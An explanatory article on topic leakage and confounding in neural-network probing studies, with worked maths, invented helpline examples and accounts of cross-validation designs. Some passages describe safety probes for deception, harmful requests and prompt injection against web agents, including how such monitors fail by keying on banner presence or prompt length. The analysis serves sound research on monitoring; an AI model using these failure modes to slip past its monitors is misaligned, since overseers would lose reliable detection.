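# Topic leakage and confounding in probing studies

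## Probes and what their accuracy is taken to show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network. It predicts a property of the text the network is processing, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a request is harmful. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe predicts the property well on new texts, researchers commonly conclude that the network holds information about that property.

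The conclusion can be wrong when texts with the property are about different topics from texts without it. *CG-Probes* (2026), a study of probes that grade patients' queries to hospitals, gives an example. Queries about liver metastases are easy to tell apart from queries about parking, so a probe can predict the grade from the topic without detecting what the grade was supposed to measure.

### From a text to a score

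A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. The base version of BERT, a 2018 model that many probing studies use, has 12 layers and produces 768 numbers per token at each layer. Probing studies often need one list per text, which they commonly get by averaging the lists for all its tokens.

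Call the resulting list $x$, with $d$ numbers in it. A linear probe has one weight for each number, plus a constant called the bias:

$$s = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $p$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text has the property. For a toy activation of two numbers, $(1.0,\ 0.5)$, a probe with weights $(2,\ -1)$ and bias $-0.5$ gives $s = 1$ and a $p$ of about 0.73.

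Training picks the weights and bias that minimise the logistic loss (also called cross-entropy) over $N$ labelled texts, where $y_i$ is 1 if text $i$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

The loss on the toy text is 0.31 if it has the property and 1.31 if it lacks it, and the loss for a wrong answer grows with the probe's confidence. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, pointed out that minimizing this loss for a linear probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Many researchers prefer linear probes to bigger ones because a bigger probe may "learn the task" by itself, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) puts it, and its score then reflects the probe more than the network.

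The score comes from test items that the researcher kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of them that the probe labels correctly once someone has fixed a threshold, often $p = 0.5$. AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive item gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

Suppose a probe gives three positive items scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three negative items scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It scores the positive item higher in seven of the nine positive-negative pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Its accuracy is 4 out of 6 at a threshold of 0.5 and 5 out of 6 at a threshold of 0.3. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a lower value means the probe ranks negative items above positive ones more often than not.

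Accuracy and AUROC can disagree badly. In *Topic Aware Probing*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024) used 2,566 sentences containing phrases such as "blow a trumpet", of which 2,016 used the phrase idiomatically. A rule that labels every sentence idiomatic gets 79% accuracy on that set but an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A high AUROC can also mislead, because it measures how well a probe ranks cases, while an alarm also needs a threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe meant to predict whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction that an attacker had planted in its tool results. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set in advance to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

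### A short history

Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. A year later, Alain and Bengio used the method in image recognition and named the classifiers "probes". They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, their probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they measured.

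Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) introduced the influential set of tests for language in *What you can cram into a single vector*. Their ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences, ranged from guessing a sentence's length to spotting two swapped words. They took care to avoid giveaways. In the tense task, for example, no main verb form in the test set also appeared as a main verb in training. A simple word-counting classifier still reached 77.7% on tense, where guessing gives 50%, because the other verbs in a sentence usually share the main verb's tense. This is a property of English rather than a fault in the dataset, but it shows how much the surrounding words can reveal about a label.

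Belinkov's review collected the existing objections to probing. One is that an accuracy of 87.8% can't be called high without something to compare it with, such as the probe's accuracy on a control task, where it learns random labels. Another is that high accuracy does not show that the network uses the information.

Probes have since moved from linguistics into safety work, where developers want to monitor language models for deception and misuse. They need little extra compute because the model already computes the activations while answering. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that check whether users are asking Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks, and report that their findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*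 (2026) raises the concern that deception probes may pick up artifacts of a particular dataset.

Misreading a probe's score has more serious consequences in safety monitoring than it did in linguistics. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that a harmfulness probe on the model Gemma-3-4b-it scored 99.6% on data similar to its training data, but only 29.5% on HarmBench and 34.2% on AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests it was not trained on. These collections differ from the training data in subject, wording and format, so the drop can't be attributed to topic alone. The results still show that a probe with a near-perfect score on familiar data can miss most harmful requests in a new dataset.

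### Three claims that a high score is used to support

A probe's high test score supports three claims to very different degrees. The *prediction claim* is that the label can be predicted from the activations. The *representation claim* is that the model represents the target property itself, such as urgency, falsehood or harmfulness. The *use claim* is that the model uses that representation to produce its output.

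Probe accuracy is direct evidence for the prediction claim, at least for texts like those in the test set. The claim is modest, because a frozen model computes its activations from its input, so they carry no information about the label beyond what the full input already carries, as Gao shows formally. The activations can, however, make that information easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw hexadecimal code of the same image. The code holds no less information, but only the photograph would help a person who needs to get away in time. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the activations can extract the label.

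Claiming that a network represents a property goes further than reporting that a probe can predict it. Conneau and colleagues made this claim explicitly when they wrote that a successful tense classifier means the network is "storing readable tense information". Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, explains that the probe may instead have learned from its labelled examples to reconstruct the label using correlations unrelated to the property.

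Showing that a model uses a property that a probe can read requires interventions, and these often fail to support the claim. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations. Removing properties that a probe could read very well did not always affect the model's word predictions much. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B raised a toxicity probe's score and which ones determined the next word. Removing the features that fed only the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted word. This result partly follows from their method, since they had selected features that played no part in the prediction. When they removed the features that contributed to both the probe's score and the prediction, the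 predicted word changed in 38% of cases.

Confounding by subject matter doesn't undermine the prediction claim. If urgent messages in a dataset are mostly medical, urgency really is predictable from the activations in that dataset. But the score is not evidence for or against the representation claim, because it would be the same if the model had an excellent representation of medicine and none of urgency. The score therefore doesn't support the use claim either, since a model can't use a representation it doesn't have.

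Palit and colleagues found apparent topic leakage in a probe for sentiment in film reviews. The most informative feature behind the probe's score appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was about equally active on favourable and unfavourable texts, which suggested to them that it tracked the domain of the text. A feature that is equally active on both classes can't separate them, so the probe must also have had some signal of polarity, but its score varied with the subject too.

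### Why topic is such an easy signal

Language models learn by predicting words, either the next one or one hidden during training. Which words are likely depends heavily on the text's topic. After "chemotherapy", for example, "oncologist" is much more likely than "goalkeeper". A model that didn't keep track of topic would therefore predict words badly. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher make this link between topic and word prediction explicit, and it is why they suspect topic first when a probe on such a model succeeds.

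Many tokens in a text also usually indicate its topic. In a message about a tumour, almost every noun is related to medicine, while the urgency may depend on the word "today". Averaging over tokens preserves the information they share but dilutes any signal carried by only one. Kramár and colleagues encountered this dilution with long prompts that contained a small harmful passage, and one of their remedies was a probe that uses the highest-scoring token instead of an average.

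A linear boundary can separate $N$ points in $d$ dimensions under any labelling, even a random one, if the points are in general position (no accidental alignments) and $N \le d + 1$. BERT represents each text with 768 numbers, so this covers any dataset of up to 769 texts, and many probing datasets have only a few hundred. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) used 107,520 numbers for each step that a web-browsing agent took, with the steps drawn from only 80 browsing sessions.

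In that situation, many directions fit the training data perfectly, and the data provide no basis for picking the one that corresponds to the target property. The test score may not identify it either. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), with 100 examples per class, probes reached a cross-validated AUROC of about 1 at every strength of regularisation (the penalty that keeps weights small), so the score provided no basis for choosing between them. The most heavily penalised probe was almost identical to the difference between the average activations of the two classes. *CG-Probes* warns that this difference can reflect topic whenever the two classes have different mixtures of topics.

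Alain and Bengio had already cautioned that a probe with too many features can fit random labels, which would make its measurements meaningless. Testing on new items reveals this error, because memorised noise doesn't improve accuracy on them, but it doesn't reveal reliance on a topic cue that is equally predictive in the training and test sets.

### Two senses of "topic"

In the everyday sense, a topic is what a reader would say a text is about. Researchers get it from metadata, such as a newspaper section or school subject, or from people who label the texts. A topic can also mean a pattern of words that tend to occur together, which a program called a topic model estimates. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher use latent semantic indexing, which starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each text and compresses it to a small number of dimensions. Texts whose words occur in similar contexts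 end up close together. Millière notes that this happens even when the words themselves never appear together.

The two senses usually agree, but a surgeon's letter and a patient's forum post may concern the same tumour and share few words, and a crime report and a review of a heist film may use the same words about different things. Someone also has to choose the number of topics in a topic model. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher used anything from 5 to 50, and randomly merged topics that had too few examples of either label into others, so some of their topics had no subject that a reader could name.

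The model's grouping of words may match neither sense exactly. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (2023) compared same-topic word pairs in a BERT model with the pairs that co-occur most often in Wikipedia. The same-topic pairs had more similar internal vectors, so raw co-occurrence doesn't seem to fully explain the grouping, though the comparison was preliminary. Balancing a probing study's classes by newspaper section can therefore still leave them with different vocabularies.

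### Format, style and length

Format (a quiz question or a news paragraph), style (clinical or chatty) and length can confound a probe's results in the same way as topic. Any of these can differ between two texts on the same subject, and any can correlate with the label.

Li and colleagues tested a probe on data whose subject matter hardly varied. Their agent worked through recorded web tasks, and the attacked versions had a banner with malicious instructions across the screenshot. A linear probe distinguished attacked steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the instructions with gibberish of the same length, keeping the banner and page the same. The probe separated these harmless banners from clean pages about as well as it had the real attacks, and in a direct comparison it did not reliably rank the malicious banner above the gibberish. With only 20 test pairs,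 they could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the presence of a banner could account for most of the 0.998 AUROC.

They also tested attacks hidden in a page's underlying text or in a tool's output. On these, a classifier using only four numbers, including the change in prompt length, scored 1.000, while the probes scored 0.705 and 0.771. The comparison favors the classifier, because measuring the change in length requires a clean version of the same step, which a monitor in real use would not have. Still, the planted text made every attacked prompt longer, whatever the page's subject, so testing on new subjects would not reveal that a probe had learned to measure length.

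## Topic confounding and topic leakage, defined and calculated

Subject matter can raise a probe's score because of what the dataset contains, or because of how the researcher divides it for testing.

A dataset has *topic confounding* when the label is more frequent in some topics than in others, so that knowing a text's topic helps to predict its label. In symbols, $P(y=1\mid t)$ differs between topics, where $t$ is the text's topic and $y$ is its label.

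*Topic leakage* occurs when the split between training and test items puts the same topics in both sets, so a probe can score well by using cues that are valid only within those topics. Whether this is an error depends on what the score is used to claim. If a hospital will use a probe only on the topics in its training data, it can reasonably test the probe on those topics. The score is misleading as evidence about texts on other topics, or as evidence that the model represents the target property.

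The calculations below use an invented example. A city helpline has 1,000 messages on ten topics, 100 on each, and its staff have labelled every message urgent or not urgent.

### What the topic alone can score

In the first version of the example, 80% of the messages are urgent in each of five subjects, including medicine, and 20% are urgent in each of the other five, including plumbing. Half of all the messages are urgent, so a predictor that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

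Now take a predictor that knows only the topic. It has to give one answer, $g(t)$, to every message on topic $t$, so its accuracy is

$$\sum_t P(t)\,P(y = g(t)\mid t)$$

Each term is largest when $g(t)$ is the more common label in that topic. The best accuracy from topic alone is therefore

$$A_{\text{topic}} = \sum_t P(t)\,\max_y P(y\mid t)$$

Each of the 10 topics has $P(t) = 0.1$ and a majority label with a frequency of 0.8, so a probe can reach an accuracy of $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$ by predicting each topic's majority label, without detecting urgency.

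A random split lets the predictor learn each topic's majority label. If 800 messages go into training, each topic contributes about 80 of them. Only 20 messages in a topic lack the majority label, so the majority can't be in doubt unless the training set includes 40 or fewer of that topic's messages. The predictor therefore almost always learns the right label for each topic, and it classifies about 80% of the 200 test messages correctly.

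The AUROC is also 0.80 if the predictor ranks messages by the share of urgent messages in their topic. An urgent message comes from a mostly urgent topic with probability 0.8, and a non-urgent message comes from a mostly non-urgent topic with probability 0.8. The urgent message ranks higher with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and ties with probability 0.32. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

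AUROC sometimes detects confounding that accuracy misses. If 90% of messages were urgent in five topics and 60% in five others, the best guess would be "urgent" for every topic. The formula would then give 75%, the same accuracy as a predictor that ignores the topic. But ranking messages by their topic's rate of urgency would give an AUROC of 0.70.

The predictor has no label frequencies for topics absent from training. Suppose the test set consists of two such topics, one mostly urgent and one mostly non-urgent. Answering "urgent" every time is right for 80% of one topic and 20% of the other, or 50% overall. Guessing separately for each topic also averages 50%. The exact figure depends on which topics the researcher holds out. If only one topic is held out, a predictor that always gives the more common training label scores only 20%, because five of the nine remaining topics have the opposite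 majority label from the held-out topic.

The fall to about 50% also assumes that an unseen topic doesn't resemble any one training topic more than the others. Real probes work from activations, which tend to be similar for related topics. Suppose the held-out topics are dentistry, where 80% of examples are urgent, and roofing, where 20% are. A probe that has learned to call medical vocabulary urgent and building vocabulary non-urgent will still score 80%. If only dentistry resembles a training topic, the expected score is 65%, the average of 80% on dentistry and 50% on roofing.

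*Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong, 2024) studies this problem in programs that judge whether two texts have the same author. It uses "topic leakage" more narrowly, for test topics that are nominally new but resemble training topics. The data were fan fiction, with the source story as the topic. An ordinary split could put *X-Men: Evolution* in the training set and *X-Men: The Movie* in the test set.

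They built a model that was meant to fail on new topics. It masked the most frequent words, such as "the" and "are", and compared only the remaining content words. Its overall score (the mean of four measures) on stories absent from training was 0.874 with 70 randomly chosen stories and 0.852 with 70 stories chosen to be unlike each other. The difference was statistically significant, but the model did well in both cases. Some topical overlap probably remained in the second set, and authors may also favor the same content words across stories. A high score on nominally new topics therefore didn't rule out reliance on content words.

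### Leakage when every topic is balanced

In the second version of the example, 50% of the messages in every topic are urgent. The formula gives $A_{\text{topic}} = 0.5$, so there is no confounding. But the words that indicate urgency differ by topic. Urgent medical messages mention "bleeding", and urgent plumbing messages mention a pipe that has "burst".

Suppose each topic has one such word, which appears in 90% of its urgent messages and in none of the non-urgent messages on any of the ten topics. A probe that responds to any of the ten words labels 90% of urgent messages and all non-urgent ones correctly, so it scores 95% under a random split. In messages about electrical faults, where the word that marks urgency is "sparking", none of the ten words appear, so the probe labels everything non-urgent and scores 50%. On messages about photography, its accuracy falls to 35% if 30% of the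 non-urgent messages mention a camera's "burst" mode and the urgent ones use none of the ten words.

| Invented dataset | What the predictor uses | New messages on the same topics | Messages on unfamiliar topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics 80% or 20% urgent | Topic only | 80% | about 50% |
| All topics 50% urgent | Topic only | 50% | 50% |
| All topics 50% urgent | Ten topic-specific words | 95% | 50% |

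The 95% doesn't prove that the probe relies on a word list. The model might represent "bleeding" and "burst" along a common direction for urgency. A probe that found this direction could also recognise "sparking", but on a random split it would score the same 95% as a probe that relies on a word list.

Confounding can also occur without leakage. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the first dataset and tests it on topics that are absent from training and unlike the training topics. Knowledge of the training topics no longer helps the probe on the test, but the training data are as confounded as before, so the probe may still have learned to recognise medicine instead of urgency. If it has, the low test score will show that something is wrong, but the probe will still be recognising medicine.

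*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) encountered both errors while assembling datasets of editors' choices, and had to fix them separately. Its classifiers used text rather than activations. One task was to predict which articles a newspaper had placed highest on its homepage. Breaking news and disasters sit at the top and lifestyle pieces at the bottom, and balancing the topics reduced the AUROC from 0.984 to about 0.753.

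A separate run reached 0.86, well above that corrected estimate. The run had split the data by row, and 99% of the headlines also appeared in another row's list of stories that shared a homepage. The classifier could therefore learn from its training rows which stories were big that day. The leaking cue belonged to a news cycle rather than a topic, but like "bleeding" in the invented example, it was valid only for the items in the dataset.

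The same project took the two steps in the opposite order when predicting which press releases news outlets would cover. Keeping each publisher's releases on one side of the split lowered the AUROC from 0.640 to 0.584, and then balancing topics lowered it to 0.546. Either step alone would have left some of the inflation.

### How confounding changes a probe's direction

Some researchers use the difference between the two classes' average activations as the probe's weights instead of fitting a logistic regression. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that these weights can also pick up topic in an unbalanced dataset. A short derivation gives the size of the error.

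Assume that the mean activation of texts with topic $t$ and label $y$ is

$$a + m_t + y\,d$$

where $a$ is common to all texts, $m_t$ is the contribution of the topic, and $d$ is the change that urgency makes. The average over all urgent texts weights each topic by its share of the urgent texts, $P(t\mid 1)$, and the average over non-urgent texts uses $P(t\mid 0)$:

$$\mu_1 = a + d + \sum_t P(t\mid 1)\,m_t, \qquad \mu_0 = a + \sum_t P(t\mid 0)\,m_t$$

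Subtracting one from the other removes $a$:

$$\mu_1 - \mu_0 = d + \sum_t \big[P(t\mid 1) - P(t\mid 0)\big]\,m_t$$

The second term is the error. It is zero if each topic makes up the same share of the urgent texts as of the non-urgent texts, and it grows as those shares diverge and as the topics get farther apart in activation space.

Take two topics of equal size, medicine at 80% urgent and plumbing at 20%, and activations of two numbers each. Let $a = (0,0)$, $m_{\text{med}} = (2,0)$, $m_{\text{plumb}} = (-2,0)$ and $d = (0,1)$. The first number then holds only topic and the second only urgency. Medicine makes up 80% of the urgent messages and 20% of the others, and plumbing the reverse, so

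$$\mu_1 - \mu_0 = (0,1) + 0.6\,(2,0) - 0.6\,(-2,0) = (2.4,\ 1)$$

This direction is 67 degrees away from $d$. Ignoring random variation between messages, the probe's scores are:

| Message | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, urgent | (2, 1) | 5.8 |
| Medicine, not urgent | (2, 0) | 4.8 |
| Plumbing, urgent | (−2, 1) | −3.8 |
| Plumbing, not urgent | (−2, 0) | −4.8 |

A threshold halfway between the class means lies at 0.5. The probe therefore classifies every medical message as urgent and every plumbing message as non-urgent, which makes it 80% accurate, the same as a predictor that uses only the topic. The toy model's second number represents urgency perfectly, so a probe that used it alone would have been 100% accurate. This probe misses it because the class means differ more in topic than in urgency.

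Its AUROC is 0.96, because urgent messages score higher than non-urgent ones within each topic, and the only pairs in the wrong order are those that match an urgent plumbing message with a non-urgent medical one. A researcher who reported only AUROC could easily overlook the problem.

*CG-Probes*, the study of patients' queries, fits this account. It computed its two urgency directions largely by subtracting queries on the same topic, which cancels $m_t$. For a third scale, the sensitivity of the subject matter, it had no such pairs, and it compared 82% of the most sensitive queries with a general average of administrative ones. Topic accounted for 81% of the variance in the third probe's scores, compared with 12% and 22% for the urgency probes. The missing pairs can't explain all of this difference, because any measure of a subject's sensitivity will vary with the subject.

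Logistic regression doesn't have to follow the class means. In the toy example, it could separate the classes using the second number alone. But where the evidence of urgency is ambiguous, topic helps to reduce the training loss, and the probe has a reason to use it. Bayes' rule shows how much. For a text with wording $x$ on topic $t$,

$$\frac{P(1\mid x,t)}{P(0\mid x,t)} = \frac{P(x\mid 1,t)}{P(x\mid 0,t)} \times \frac{P(1\mid t)}{P(0\mid t)}$$

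Suppose a phrase is three times as common in urgent messages as in non-urgent ones, in both topics. In medicine, the odds that a message containing the phrase is urgent are $3 \times 4 = 12$, a probability of 92%. In plumbing they are $3 \times \tfrac14 = 0.75$, or 43%. The most accurate predictor for this dataset therefore calls the phrase urgent in medicine and non-urgent in plumbing. A probe that does the same has learned its training problem well, but that problem is the wrong one because it rewards using the topic.

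Experiments with edited text confirm that probes learn such correlations. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) trained several kinds of probe, including class-mean and logistic ones, to predict whether a restaurant review praised the service. In the training data, opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on reviews edited to change only the opinion of the food. On Qwen2.5-7B, these edits moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe. All of these probes were statistically equivalent to the best one in AUROC.

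The correlation can be specific to the dataset. First-person words such as "I" and "my" appear about equally often in favourable and unfavourable product reviews (68% and 66%). When Klein selected training reviews so that first-person wording went with negative sentiment 90% of the time, adding or removing that wording shifted the sentiment score of the most accurate Qwen probes by 11% to 22% of the gap between the classes. Training on uncorrelated data removed most of these systematic shifts.

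It didn't remove all of them, perhaps because a topic's direction can overlap with the direction being probed for. Balancing the topics removes the error term, so the probe's direction is exactly $d$. But a text's score still includes $d \cdot m_t$, which is zero only if the urgency and topic directions are perpendicular. If parking messages had $m_{\text{park}} = (0,2)$ in the toy example, a probe with direction $d$ would give a non-urgent parking message a score of 2, higher than the score of an urgent medical message. Klein found this kind of overlap in the restaurant reviews, where the directions for service and food had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83 (1 would mean identical directions).

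The derivation also assumes that urgency adds the same $d$ in every topic, and the dataset with "bleeding" and "burst" breaks this assumption. Let urgency add $c + e_t$ instead, where $c$ is common to all topics and $e_t$ is peculiar to topic $t$. With ten balanced topics, the class-mean direction becomes

$$w = c + \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_t e_t$$

Suppose the $e_t$ are perpendicular to each other and to $c$, with $c$ of length 1 and each $e_t$ of length 3. Within a training topic, urgency raises the score by $w \cdot (c + e_t) = 1 + 9/10 = 1.9$. In a new topic, whose $e_t$ contributed nothing to $w$, it raises the score by 1. Nearly half of the separation between urgent and non-urgent messages within the training topics is therefore specific to those topics, even though topic does not predict the label. If $c$ is zero, the whole separation is specific to the training topics.

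### Near-copies and pairs with opposite labels

Topic leakage concerns different texts on the same subject. A test set can also contain near-copies of training texts, which a probe can recognise individually without learning anything about their subject. Deleting duplicates removes this second problem but not topic leakage, because two separately written messages about bleeding both stay in the dataset.

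Near-copies can also raise or lower a score, depending on their labels. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a standard archive of time-series datasets, shows both effects with exact copies. In one dataset, a classifier correctly classified 100% of the test series that were also in the training set, but only 68.1% of the rest. In another, where some copies had conflicting labels, it correctly classified none of the repeated series and 98.6% of the others.

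Probing studies commonly address topic confounding with pairs of texts that are almost the same but have opposite labels, since both texts share a subject. These pairs cause a problem if the split puts one text in the training set and the other in the test set, because the test text then closely matches a training text with the opposite label.

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes to detect when a passage contradicts information a language model learned in training. The probes' training data came from NQ-Swap, which pairs each original example with a version in which a wrong answer replaces the right one. A random split by row often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. With that split, accuracy at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Accuracy was 0.56 when Yen kept both versions of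 each example in the same set.

A probe can score below chance because of the way it fits its training data. Yen had only 852 activations, few enough for a linear probe on this model to fit almost any labelling. Suppose the two members of a pair have opposite labels and activations $p$ and $p + d$, where $p$ is specific to the pair and much larger than $d$. If the positive member is in the training set, the probe can fit its label by giving $p$ a high score. The negative member, in the test set, shares $p$, so it gets a high score too. The probe therefore tends to give test items their partners' labels, which are always wrong.

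The best layer reached about 0.88 with the pairs kept together, so the 0.244 doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Yen concludes that accuracy under the leaky split shouldn't be used to choose a layer.

The same fault affected the first version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), and the third version corrects it. Kirin tested whether probes could tell which of two replies to a request a person had preferred, but 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. A probe that judged each reply separately was right only 21.75% of the time, which Kirin first took as a sign that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. If the probe was right on 54.9% of the test replies without a partner in the training set, as it was under a clean split, then it was right on only about 10% of those with one.

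A second probe in the same study had the opposite error, a score that was too high. Its input was the difference between the two replies' activations, and each pair appeared twice in the data, once as the difference and once as its negative. Because the probe had no bias term, fitting one version also made it classify the other correctly. Its score fell from 84.5% to about 61% after Kirin split the data by pair and made smaller corrections.

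Some leaks fall between near-copies and shared topics. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests hallucination detectors on questions about scientists, with several questions per person and no repeated rows. One detector, a small neural network trained on activations, had an AUROC of 0.730 when all questions about a person were on the same side of the split and 0.904 when they could fall on both sides. Another detector's AUROC rose only from 0.908 to 0.917. A ranking of methods on a split with this leak may therefore partly reflect how much the leak inflates each method's score.

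Keeping each pair, or all questions about one person, on the same side of the split does not prevent topic leakage. If the helpline's staff wrote an urgent and a non-urgent version of every message and kept each pair together, hundreds of other messages about bleeding and burst pipes would still be on both sides.

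## Random splits and topic-held-out splits

A random split estimates how well a probe will do on new texts about the topics in its training data, while a topic-held-out split estimates how well it will do on topics absent from that data. In the invented example, the helpline's staff would need the second estimate if they planned to take messages about public transport as well as the original ten topics.

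Write $A_t$ for the probe's expected accuracy on new items from topic $t$. A random split estimates

$$A_{\text{random}} = \sum_{t \in T} P(t)\,A_t$$

where $T$ is the set of training topics. A topic-held-out split estimates the average of $A_t$ over topics outside $T$. Each held-out topic supplies one observation of that average. A dataset of 1,000 messages on ten topics therefore gives 1,000 observations for the first estimate and only ten for the second.

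### Four procedures

Random k-fold cross-validation has three steps:

1. Shuffle the items and divide them into $k$ folds of equal size, often five. In the stratified version, every fold gets the same share of each label.
2. Train the probe on all the folds but one, and score it on the remaining fold.
3. Repeat until every fold has served as the test set once, and average the $k$ scores.

Grouped k-fold replaces the shuffling of items with a shuffling of groups:

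1. Give every item a group, such as its topic, its source document or the person it is about.
2. Distribute whole groups among the $k$ folds, keeping the folds as close as possible in size and in their share of each label.
3. Train, score and average as before.

A grouped split holds out topics only if each group is a topic. If each group is a single document, one document on a subject can still be in the training set and another in the test set.

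Leave-one-topic-out is grouped k-fold with one topic per fold. On the helpline data, it means training ten probes, each on 900 messages about nine topics, and testing each on the 100 messages about the tenth. It leaves the most training data possible for a topic-held-out split and gives a separate score for each topic.

Leave-one-dataset-out treats each source dataset as a group. Researchers use it when they have merged several datasets, and it is usually the hardest of these tests. Datasets tend to differ in format, language and labelling rules as well as in topic, so researchers can't attribute a lower score to topic alone.

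Comparing a random split with a topic-held-out split is fair only if both leave the same amount of training data. A simple way to ensure this is to train one probe and test it on both seen and unseen topics. With ten topics, for example, the researcher sets aside one whole topic and a fifth of the messages in each of the other nine, then trains the probe on the rest. Its seen-topic score comes from the messages set aside from the nine topics, and its unseen-topic score from the tenth topic.

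### Keeping held-out topics out of every choice

Even when none of its texts are in the training set, a held-out topic can influence a probe through the researchers' choice of layer, regularisation strength and scaling for the activations (usually subtracting each number's mean and dividing by its standard deviation). If they try every layer on the held-out topics and report the best score, part of that score is luck. Suppose 30 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and their measured scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best measured score will be about 0.80 on average. In practice, neighbouring layers are similar, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. The inflation is larger when there are few held-out topics, because each score is noisier.

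The remedy is a second round of holding out inside the first. With plumbing as the held-out topic, it goes like this:

1. Set aside every plumbing message.
2. Hold out each of the other nine topics in turn. For every candidate layer and penalty, compute the scaling on the eight topics still in training, train a probe, and score it on the ninth.
3. Choose the layer and penalty with the best average over those nine scores.
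4. Recompute the scaling on all nine topics, train the probe again, and score it on plumbing once.

Doing this for all ten topics, with 12 layers and five penalties, takes 5,400 inner training runs, which is feasible for linear probes. An inner random split would take less compute, but it would select the settings that work best on topics the probe was trained on.

Fixing the settings beforehand avoids the problem. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model had correctly answered a question about a company's accounts. Wang set the layer in advance at two-thirds of the network's depth and computed the scaling within each training fold.

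### Topic-aware probing

In 2024, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher published a procedure that they call topic-aware probing. It reverses leave-one-topic-out by training each probe on a single topic and testing it on all the others:

1. Divide the dataset into $n$ topics with latent semantic indexing, the topic model described earlier.
2. Divide each topic into five folds with the same proportion of labels.
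3. Train a probe on four folds of one topic.
4. Score it on that topic's fifth fold. This is a seen topic score.
5. Score it on the corresponding fold of every other topic. These are unseen topic scores.
6. Repeat for every fold and every topic, and average the two kinds of score separately.

With ten topics, this produces 50 probes, 50 seen scores and 450 unseen scores. They repeated the procedure with ten topic models, which had from 5 to 50 topics in steps of five, and averaged the results so that they wouldn't depend on one choice of topic count. The probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer. Its input was the average activation of a sentence at one layer of BERT or RoBERTa, a related model from 2019. They scored the probes by AUROC.

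The first comparison of seen and unseen topics used a task that topic shouldn't help with. Half of the 119,998 sentences had two neighbouring words swapped, and the probe had to tell which. Swapping words leaves a sentence's vocabulary unchanged, so a topic model that only counts words gives both versions the same topic. The gap between scores on seen and unseen topics was about one point (a hundredth of AUROC) at most layers, and no more than 2.55 points at any layer of either model.

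The gap was much larger on the idiom task, which required the probe to distinguish idiomatic from literal uses of 53 phrases in the 2,566 sentences mentioned earlier. Gaps ranged from 8.8 to 13.3 points across the layers of both models. At layer 7, where BERT's scores were highest, the average was 0.861 on seen topics and 0.771 on unseen ones. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher concluded that the models' success with idioms is "primarily based on their ability to identify and encode topic".

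The probe on BERT's layer 7 scores 36 points above chance on seen topics and 27 points above chance on unseen ones, so it keeps three-quarters of its advantage over guessing when the topic changes. On unseen topics, it also scores 11 points higher than a probe on GloVe (0.771 against 0.657), an older method that gives each word one fixed vector and so captures little besides word co-occurrence. That lead is slightly bigger than on seen topics, so whatever BERT adds to an average of word vectors seems to carry over to new topics quite well. However, the procedure merges some small topics at random, which, according to the paper, can only shrink the gap between seen and unseen topics. The true drop on a new topic may therefore be larger than nine points.

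The standard deviations are also large. At layer 7, the gap averages 9.0 points with a standard deviation of 11.2. If gaps are roughly normally distributed, about one topic in five would have a higher score when unseen than when seen. The average gap is probably not due to chance, since random vectors in place of activations gave a gap of only 0.8 points. But its precision is hard to judge because the ten topic models all divide the same 2,566 sentences, so the scores aren't independent.

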